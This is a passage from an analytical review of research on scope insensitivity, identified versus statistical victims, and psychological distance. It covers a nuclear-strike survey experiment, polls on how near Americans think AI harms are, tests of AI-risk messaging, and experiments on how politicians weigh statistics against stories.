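The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. With just over 280 usable answers in each group, the results are consistent with a rise of up to about $37 between the smallest number of birds and the largest, but not with anything close to a hundredfold increase.

The main criticism is of the survey's wording, which also told people what share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route had died ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent"). Someone who cares about the population's survival rather than each duck could reasonably treat all three losses as close to nothing. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, agree that people struggle to value such small changes, but point out that real damage claims usually involve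 changes this small.

The use of nets may also have distorted people's answers. In early trials, respondents often tried to guess what a policy would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, and the nets would cost the same however many birds they saved. But the team found a similar result in a second survey, where both problems were smaller. People would pay no more for centres that could handle all oil spills than for centres that could handle only small ones.

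Exxon had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* notes that much of the criticism of the method appeared in a volume Exxon sponsored. But Desvousges later recalled expecting the bird survey to pass the test.

### The value function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a general explanation of why concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as nobody dying. The value function, which describes how good or bad each gain or loss feels, is steep near the reference point and flattens further out, so the first death makes a large difference to how people feel and the 20,000th makes hardly any. In *Valuing life*, Slovic compares this to eyesight, where a faint light visible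 in a dark room disappears in a bright one.

The square root is a simple curve with this shape. If felt loss equals the square root of the number of deaths, then cutting deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 is worth

√20,000 − √12,000 ≈ 141 − 110 ≈ 32 units,

while cutting them from 8,000 to zero is worth

√8,000 − √0 ≈ 89 units.

Both measures save 8,000 lives, but the second feels almost three times as valuable. Someone who believes every life has equal worth should value the two measures equally. Slovic allows one exception, that lives could matter more as losses approach the point where a whole people or species would die out.

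### Fourteen versions of a war

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested this prediction on 2,957 American adults, aiming for equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. Participants read an invented news story in which Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier and the United States is fighting a ground war it will eventually win. They chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war sooner.

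The story had fourteen versions, which combined two figures for the Iranian civilians the bomb would kill, 100,000 or 2 million, with seven descriptions of American losses. In five of these descriptions, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 more American soldiers, and the bomb would reduce that number to zero. The sixth described political tension at home instead of soldiers' deaths. In the seventh, the bomb would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000.

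The table shows the percentage who preferred the nuclear strike. Each figure comes from about 200 people, so it could easily be off by six or seven points.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| 8,000 | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| 20,000 | 45.9 | 35.9 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

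Support rose with the number of soldiers at risk, but less and less steeply. For the smaller strike, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 added about as much support as raising it from 20,000 to 40,000.

More people supported the strike when it would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, as the value function predicts. The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* gives the probability that this difference is real as 97.5 per cent for the smaller strike, 85 per cent for the larger one and 98.1 per cent for both together. In groups of this size, the first two probabilities correspond to gaps of roughly 9 and 4 percentage points, so support for each strike must have been around 27 per cent when 12,000 soldiers would still die.

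On the square-root curve, saving 1,000 soldiers out of 1,000 and cutting deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 are both worth about 32 units, so they should attract the same support. Actual support was about 25 per cent and 27 per cent respectively. The samples were too small to expect such a close match, and many other curves would fit as well.

The result also has explanations that do not involve the value function. Zero deaths may be special, as Slovic's team suggests, because a plan that saves everyone leaves nobody to mourn. A nuclear strike may also look like a failure if 12,000 Americans still die after it.

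### Numbing and favouring one's own side

Slovic and colleagues attribute support for the strikes partly to numbing towards Iranian deaths, but numbing alone cannot explain why anyone would kill 100,000 people to save 100. On the square-root curve, 100,000 deaths feel like 316 units of loss and 100 deaths feel like 10. Someone this numb would still reject the strike unless they also gave American losses about 32 times as much weight as Iranian ones. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, the felt losses are 316 and 200, so a weight of 1.6 would be enough. Numbing greatly reduces the favouritism needed to support a strike, but some favouritism or another motive is still necessary.

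Several results suggest motives of this kind. In all ten versions of the story in which the bomb would completely prevent a stated number of soldiers' deaths, women supported the strike more than men did. When the story did not mention soldiers' deaths, women supported it slightly less than men did. The researchers think women cared more about protecting the troops.

Some participants wanted to punish. The survey measured eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Among people who held at least five of them, over 40 per cent would use either bomb to save 100 soldiers. Among people who held one or none, 1 per cent would use the smaller bomb and 8 per cent the larger. One participant who favoured bombing wrote, "There are no civilians in a land that is a proxy terrorist state." This person favoured bombing partly because it would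 kill people, not because they had lost track of how many would die.

Indifference to numbers can also come from principle. With 100 soldiers at risk, raising Iranian deaths from 100,000 to 2 million did not reduce support for a nuclear strike. That resembles extreme numbing, but most participants rejected both strikes, and of those who chose the ground war every time, more than four in five said it mattered to them that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons. Someone with that view will reject the strike at either death toll, and so will give the same answers as someone who cannot feel the difference.

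### Attention, painful feelings and a drop in the bucket

One explanation for numbing is that attention is limited. In *Valuing life*, Slovic compares attention to a spotlight with a narrow beam. People cannot concentrate on two victims as closely as on one, so their feelings weaken as the number grows, and more tangible matters, such as the cost of helping, outweigh them. Slovic uses this to explain why governments did nothing while killers murdered about 800,000 people in Rwanda in 1994. But governments also had political and military reasons to stay out, so the case is weak evidence about feelings. The experimental support comes largely from studies in which people gave less help to a group of victims than to a single victim, and the large retest by Majumder and colleagues did not find that pattern.

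Another explanation is that people could feel more for a large group but stop themselves, because the feelings would be painful and acting on them expensive. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed 120 people either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. Participants who knew they would later have to say how much they would donate felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while the others felt more for the eight. This fits the explanation, because only the first group expected to be asked about donating.

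Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and did not reproduce the result. Compassion was roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher for eight children than for one, whether or not people had heard about a donation. Seeing eight children also worsened people's mood more than seeing one did. The team included Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who had long argued for the rival view that people have a limited capacity for feeling.

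The replication was a poor test of suppression, however, because its instructions barely changed what people expected. Among those told nothing about donating, 59 per cent expected a request for money, compared with 67 per cent of those warned of one. Grouping people by their stated expectations did not reproduce the 2011 pattern either, though people who expect a request may differ in other ways. The experiment is more informative about compassion collapse. People felt slightly more compassion, not less, when there were eight times as many children, so the result shows numbing but no collapse.

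People may also be less willing to help when their help would reach only a small share of those in need. *Valuing life* describes a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people were less willing to send aid to a Rwandan refugee camp if the camp was larger, even though the aid would save 4,500 lives whatever the camp's size.

The value function makes the same prediction, since saving 4,500 people from a large total is a step along the flat part of the curve. Another result from the same study helps distinguish the two accounts. Participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. If people cared only about the share saved, the second median would have been 174,000, because 9,000 is 60 per cent of 15,000. If they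 followed the square-root curve, it would have been about 46,000. The actual median lies between these figures, so people may respond to both the share and the number. A steadily rising curve of a different shape might also fit the answers.

A drop-in-the-bucket feeling cannot fully explain the results of the war experiment. Wherever the bomb would reduce American deaths to zero, it would save all the soldiers at risk, yet support still rose with the number of soldiers saved.

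### Seeing the options side by side

People who judge one option at a time (separate evaluation) often have no idea whether a number is large. According to evaluability theory, which the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996, a number is much easier to use when people can compare it with another (joint evaluation). Few people know how bad 20,000 dead ducks are, though they can see that 200,000 are worse. Each person in the bird study saw only one of the numbers. Kevin Boyle, one of the study's co-authors, notes in a foreword to its 2010 edition that surveys find more sensitivity to scale when they let people compare several levels of damage, though they may also overstate what people would really pay by a wider margin.

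Slovic's team used the war story to test how comparison affects choices. After their first decision, participants learned that the military had a revised plan with two possible targets. They could now continue the ground war, kill 100,000 civilians or kill 2 million. The figures below exclude the versions in which 12,000 soldiers would still die.

Of the people who first considered only the strike killing 2 million, 27.6 per cent supported it. When shown all three options, only 5.1 per cent still did. Comparison corrected their judgement in this respect, because the smaller strike would save the same soldiers and kill 1.9 million fewer people. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40.0 per cent. One participant called the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians, "kind of like a bargain", and 169 of the 888 people who had preferred the ground war now chose it.

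Some of these people may have been consistent. A person can think that saving the soldiers justifies 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, and could not have expressed that view when only the larger strike was offered. The other half of the sample first considered only the smaller strike, and 31.6 per cent supported it. When the larger strike was added, 28.2 per cent chose the smaller and 4.0 per cent the larger, a total of 32.2 per cent. Both halves now had the same three options, but support for a nuclear strike was 8 points higher among those who had seen the larger one first, a gap that consistent preferences cannot explain.

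In 2025, before the paper came out, Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* called this a decoy effect, the marketing trick of adding an inferior product to make another look good. The published results do not support that description. The proper test was in the half of the sample that saw the smaller strike first, because the option the researchers then added, the larger strike, was inferior. Support for the smaller strike fell slightly in that group. Some people switched to the larger strike, and others, apparently shocked at seeing both figures together, went back to the ground war.

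Whether comparison improved the choices overall depends on what one counts. The following estimates assume that one participant, picked at random, makes the decision, and they ignore retaliation and any later war that the first strike might make more likely. Among people who first saw the larger strike, adding the smaller one as an option raises the chance of a nuclear attack from about 28 to 40 per cent, but cuts expected Iranian deaths from about 550,000 to 140,000. Among people who first saw the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changes the chance of a nuclear attack, but raises expected deaths from about 32,000 to 108,000, because a few people choose the larger strike, which kills twenty times as many.

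Comparing two options helps people rank them, but it can also make the less terrible one seem acceptable when they should reject both. The political scientist Sharon Weiner tested whether explicitly listing the option of not launching a strike guards against this. According to Scientific American, more people chose not to launch when her survey listed that option than when it listed only strikes with different death tolls. Most of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

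## How near the public thinks AI harms are

The experiments on distance, victims and numbers mostly concerned climate change, charity and war. Applying them to AI means assuming that people see AI's harms as remote. Pollsters asked Americans about this repeatedly in 2026. Many respondents expect AI to harm society within 20 years, and a large minority expect it to harm them personally.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

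Psychological distance is one explanation of why some dangers worry people more than others. An older one comes from surveys in which Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactor accidents, on characteristics such as how new they were and how much people could control their own risk. In 1987 Slovic reported that most of these characteristics fell into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and threatens people who get none of the benefits. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, poorly understood, invisible to the people at risk, and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles scored low. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while unfamiliarity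 mattered less.

AI's harms would probably vary widely in both dread and unfamiliarity, though the ratings here are guesses, not survey results. Losing a job to software is frightening but familiar, since machines have been replacing workers for two centuries. Human extinction would score high on both, like nuclear power. The symptom checker's 200 deaths a year would be unfamiliar because nobody can see them, but they might arouse little dread because they happen one at a time, to people who chose to use the tool.

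Slovic's scheme treats delayed harm as part of what makes a hazard unfamiliar, so it includes one kind of psychological distance. But in these surveys a hazard could be unfamiliar and still worry people a great deal. Respondents rated nuclear power as one of the greatest risks, though few had been near a nuclear accident. People could likewise worry greatly about an AI catastrophe even if they thought it was decades away.

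### Harm to society and harm to oneself

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report these percentages:

| Expected effect | On society | On the respondent personally |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 31 |
| Positive | 16 | 23 |
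| Equally positive and negative | 31 | 27 |
| Not sure | 13 | 19 |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by 24 points when people are asked about AI's effect on society, but by only 8 when they are asked about its effect on their own lives. This gap between risk to others and risk to oneself is modest, and nearly a third of Americans expect AI to make their own lives worse.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others, which may explain part of the gap. Some respondents also have evidence for their optimism. In the same survey, 30 per cent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and only 5 per cent said they hurt it. Someone can reasonably think that AI is useful to her at work but bad for the country. Age does not explain the gap, which is 9 points among people aged 50 and over, 9 among those aged 30 to 49 and 11 among those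 under 30. It should be widest among the oldest group if it arose because older people expect to be retired or dead before the worst happens.

The gap looks far larger for jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. But only 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

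These two figures do not necessarily mean that people think job losses will happen only to others. If AI eliminated one job in ten over the decade, everybody who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine workers in ten would keep theirs. A worker who expected this would predict fewer jobs but might well not worry about their own. The 27 per cent also looks high compared with what has happened so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3 per cent had lost a job to AI and 6 per cent had found a job that AI had created.

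Fewer pollsters ask about families. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of five countries, in which 52 per cent of parents worried about their children becoming friends with an AI and 69 per cent worried about their children falling into a romantic relationship with one.

The polls provide less evidence about when people expect harm, because pollsters usually set the period themselves, ten years in Gallup's case and twenty in Pew's. Questions about pace come closest, since people who thought the harms were far off would have little reason to complain about the speed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In an October poll by AP-NORC, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), almost the same share thought it was moving too fast, and eight in ten respondents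 wanted AI to remain under human control.

Concern about AI has not risen steadily as AI has become part of daily life, though one might expect it to if closeness were what mattered. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, although far more people were using chatbots by then. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

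### Worry about extinction

Large majorities now say that even the most extreme risk from AI concerns them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. "Concerned" can mean anything from slight unease to terror, and saying it commits respondents to nothing. Still, these answers suggest that the public does not regard the idea as too remote to think about.

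Psychological distance also doesn't easily explain the trend since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups read about the same new models and would die in the same catastrophe, so it is hard to see why the danger would have come to seem closer only to liberals. Politics is a more likely explanation, perhaps because liberals associate AI with companies and a government they distrust.

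The public also seems willing to have the government act. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people could answer these questions without weighing AI against their other worries, and AI ranked low among those worries in 2025.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third experiments took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

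The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, to keep their tone and political slant similar. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate effects on society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

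People rated immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capabilities. This was true even of people who had just read headlines about AI catastrophe. The headlines did raise their belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Headlines about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, and the published p-value implies an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4.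 A large distraction effect on individual readers is therefore unlikely, at least right after they read five headlines.

Distraction might still happen in institutions, which find it harder than individual readers do to attend to two issues at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

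In the University of Zurich's statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. The main ratings support a narrower claim, because they measured what people thought AI could do and would do, not how worried they felt. The two kinds of risk scored about the same on the third rating, impact. This is odd, since a catastrophe for humanity would do far more harm than a biased hiring program. It may be another case of scope insensitivity, or the ten-point scale may not have left people room to rate a catastrophe higher.

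These experiments do not show that people discount catastrophe because it is distant. Biased software and human extinction differ in timing, but also in how many experts believe in them, whether they have happened and how probable they are. Someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe can reasonably rate misinformation as more likely without neglecting distant harms. Construal-level theory treats improbability as a kind of distance, but this does not explain why people think a catastrophe is improbable.

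To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would have to keep the harm the same. They could tell every participant that a symptom checker will cause 200 deaths a year, give everyone the same evidence and probability, and vary only whether the deaths will begin next year or in 2046. The experiments in *The As-If Machine* more directly changed how close something felt, but they did not do this for an AI harm.

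The news people read may also affect which AI risks they find credible. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of six types of risk, societal risks appeared most often, existential risks second least often, and environmental risks least often. If people find job losses and deepfakes more believable than extinction, one reason may be that they have seen many more examples of them in the news.

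### Eighteen messages

Campaigners want to know which warnings will make people act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a message test for the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank), the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI risk) and Blue State (a communications agency). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of their 1,063 American respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each.

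Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The researchers say this is because people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their lives.

Their other results do not fit that explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, though most people have more experience of anxiety than of such weapons. The respondents who reacted most strongly to the jobs and children themes were people over 65 with adult children, most of whom have neither a job nor a child at home. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, but that is still a risk to someone else. The message that most lowered the mental health theme's results was a user's personal account of an AI therapist that had made them doubt what was real. That message should have done well if vividness and a human voice were enough, as *If trying to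 communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests.

The ranking shows only how the themes compare with one another. Because people had to pick a best and a worst, some theme had to come last, even if every message would move them. This also helps to explain why 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, although the same subject loses every comparison with jobs. Quinnipiac asked about the risk by itself.

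The people who ran the test are advocates who say they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They had argued for concrete messages on psychological grounds before they reported the results. They also wrote all the messages themselves, and a better writer might have produced stronger ones about extinction. They did take some steps to limit bias, such as keeping the messages similar in length and using quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the country's population.

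In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme won the message test, but people who find it compelling may respond privately rather than take political action.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers behavioural evidence by comparing two campaigns from early 2026. About 300 people came to a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, and this was its largest ever. In a small town in Pennsylvania, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data centre, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a protest, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The townspeople were also opposing a building near their homes, and they had a specific decision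 to influence and a good chance of winning, so their success may have had little to do with how near they thought the harms of AI were.

### An evening at Harvard

One small study suggests that an argument about extinction can change people's minds if they hear it at length. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took audience questions.

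In Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people estimated both before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The rise in the median overstates the change. Participants chose between seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", but the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Sixty-one per cent of participants did not change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Upward shifts were most common among people new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two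 moved down.

The audience was also very unusual. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title probably already take the idea seriously, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, was 5 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares co-wrote the paper and has an obvious interest in the result.

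Even so, the Harvard study counts against a strong version of the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues, who write that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction. The newcomers at Harvard engaged with one for an hour, and most found it more plausible afterwards. The two studies are compatible if a sentence about extinction sounds absurd without a supporting argument and a sentence about jobs does not. But the Harvard survey measured beliefs on the same evening, so it cannot show whether anyone acted afterwards.

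### Failures people notice and miss

People may miss some harms, however close, because they cannot see them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 short scenarios, most based on real incidents. In one, a cook asks Waso for a nut-free recipe, and in another, a driver uses it to contest a parking ticket. Half the participants saw only the situation and had to say what might go wrong. The others also learned what did go wrong and judged how likely it was in real life.

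When participants had to think of failures for themselves, 27 per cent mentioned false information and 28 per cent mentioned answers that were poor in some other way. They rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' use of other people's data to build the system, neither of which a user usually sees on the screen. People who did not use AI mentioned data collection more often, and it may have been a reason for some of them to avoid AI.

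Participants who read about misuse generally thought it likely, and all those who read about school pupils using Waso to write their essays rated this "very likely". This suggests that participants did not mention such problems in the first half of the study because they had not thought of them, rather than because they considered them remote or improbable.

The design probably exaggerates the blind spots. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves using Waso, which makes bad answers easier to think of than criminals. Participants were also much keener on AI than the country as a whole, since 93 per cent used it and 43 per cent mentioned only benefits when asked about its impact.

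Participants tended to think physical injuries were less likely than other harms. They may be right, because injuries are the rarest kind of harm in published reports of AI incidents. But some assumed that people would be careful when the stakes were high. One said they would not ask an AI for a recipe for a guest with a nut allergy, because it "could be life and death."

That caution protects people from dangers they recognise. The cook knows about the allergy and can spot the nuts in the recipe. Someone who gets sensible-sounding advice about chest pain from the hypothetical symptom checker has no similar way to spot a mistake, and if she recovers, she will probably conclude that the tool works. Forty million people could use it every week and feel familiar with it without ever coming across the 200 deaths.

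## Whether legislators and lab leaders react as experiment participants do

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, online volunteers or other members of the public. The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that legislators, officials and AI lab leaders react as these people do. Political scientists have tested politicians directly, but experiments on lab leaders are lacking, so the evidence about them comes from what their companies have done.

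### Members of parliament and standard decision tasks

In 2014 and 2015, political scientists gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel standard decision tasks during interviews, and gave citizens the same tasks online. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the politicians were at least as prone to common choice anomalies as the citizens.

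One task, about statistical lives, in its standard form describes a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a one-in-three chance that nobody would. People choose the gamble more often when they read about deaths, even though the outcomes are identical. The politicians' answers shifted about as much as the citizens' did.

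The table shows the main estimates from the supporting materials for *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. About 150 members of parliament did the disease task, and up to 382 did the other tasks.

| Result | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when reading about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when reading about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
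| Kept the economic plan presented as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The loan result is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. Sheffer and colleagues assume that politicians who supported the programme were swayed by the money already lost. But in the scenario, officials projected that another $100 million would be recovered in full and make up the earlier shortfall, so anyone who trusted them had a good reason to vote yes. If past losses had swayed the politicians, support should also have risen with the size of the shortfall. It was, if anything, lower when the shortfall was $200 million (81 per cent) than when it was $50 million (86 per cent).

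The waiting task bears most directly on distance in time. Participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, politicians and citizens wanted almost the same premium for waiting. These averages leave out people who gave inconsistent answers, such as waiting for one sum but not for a larger one. About half of the citizens and 30 per cent of the politicians answered inconsistently, which suggests that politicians took more care or were more used to such choices.

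None of these tasks had an identified victim, so they support only a general resemblance between politicians and citizens, and that resemblance is disputed. *In a League of Their Own*, a chapter on Dutch local politicians, notes that some studies find no gap between elites and the public, some find mostly differences, and others fall in between.

### A patient and a percentage

An experiment in Chile came closer to comparing identified victims with statistical ones. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, asked roughly 300 elected politicians to rate a public hospital after reading about Jorge, a recent patient. Half read that the staff had treated Jorge badly but that only about 1 per cent of patients complained. The other half read that Jorge was delighted but that about 20 per cent complained.

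The politicians gave the hospital that had upset Jorge an average of 4.3 out of 10 and the other hospital 6.8, even though the other hospital had twenty times as many complaints. Chilean citizens responded similarly, but rated Jorge's hospital slightly higher, at 4.8.

The politicians may have ignored the percentages because each of them saw only one hospital's rate and had no other rate to compare it with. Cruz mentions surveys in which about 17 per cent of patients at Chile's municipal health services were dissatisfied, so 20 per cent was fairly ordinary and 1 per cent was excellent. A health minister with a table of every hospital's complaints would have known that.

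Cruz's other two experiments gave mixed results. Politicians remembered one taxpayer's complaint about the revenue service a little better than a complaint rate, scoring 0.79 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2. But when they chose between headlines about wildfires and droughts, about 80 per cent picked droughts whether or not the headline took a personal angle. Nearly all the participants held local office, and they answered at once, without consulting staff or colleagues. Cruz warns that this may exaggerate the effect on real decisions.

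Having a low opinion of a hospital is also not the same as supporting a law. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) measured 496 American state legislators' support for laws that would bring healthy food to poor neighbourhoods with no supermarket nearby. Some legislators read about Jason, an overweight boy trying to lose weight in one such neighbourhood in Philadelphia. Others read the same story told about the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of such neighbourhoods across the country, and a control group read nothing.

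Readers raised about twice as many objections to Jason's story without the map as to any other version (0.46 per reader, compared with roughly 0.2). One legislator wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." On a five-point scale, support for grants to shops selling healthy food averaged 3.10 after Jason's story alone, 3.61 after the story about the city's children alone, and 3.24 in the control group. No version clearly raised support for any of the three laws above the control group's level.

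Jorge's and Jason's stories may have had different effects because readers could blame different people. Jorge complained about the hospital's staff, whereas many Americans think people are responsible for their own weight. The map seems to have helped by showing legislators that Jason's neighbourhood was one of many. If so, a campaigner who tells legislators about Ruth Halloran should also tell them about the other 200 users a year.

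### What politicians open

Only 6.8 per cent of the legislators whom Niederdeppe and colleagues invited took part, and the response rate in Cruz's study was not much higher. Field experiments avoid this problem by sending real messages and including everyone who ignores them in the results.

Before Denmark's 2021 local elections, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 candidates the offer of a report on climate change or schools (*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, 2024). Each email highlighted one of four things, chosen at random: statistics about the problem, public opinion, rival parties' positions or media coverage. When the email highlighted statistics, 26.9 per cent of candidates opened the report, compared with 26.5 per cent for public opinion. The rate was 2.5 percentage points lower for rival parties' positions than for statistics, though chance could explain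 that gap, and 3.7 points lower for media coverage. The researchers had expected rival parties' positions to attract the most interest.

So politicians look for statistics, at least when somebody offers them. This is consistent with Cruz's result, because a person may ask for the figures and still remember the patient. Cruz cites earlier research in which citizens said they preferred statistics but responded more to one person's experience.

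*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment about AI itself. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank that works on AI emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, half of the emails were about economics and competition between countries, and half were about ethics and society. The researchers counted clicks on the links, as well as registrations for and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December.

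Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information raised it by 28 per cent, a gap too small to show that stories did better. These are relative increases. If, for illustration, 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails, 134 would have responded to the stories and 128 to the expert information. Part of the gain over the control may also have come from offering any reading material about AI.

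The experiment tested the effect of storytelling rather than the effect of an identifiable victim. Schiff and Schiff describe an economic story about growing rivalry between the United States and China, which has no victim, and an ethical story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. If a victim like Williams made a story more effective, the ethical emails should have done better than the economic ones. The two did equally well, but the comparison is weak because the topics differed in many other ways and half of the emails on them contained no story.

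A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and the person who clicks may not be the legislator. In the supermarket study, a tenth of the people who completed the legislators' survey were staff. The email experiment does show that legislative offices' attention to AI did not depend on a story. Offices in states without AI laws responded more to both kinds of content, perhaps because they had more to learn.

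### From attention to legislation

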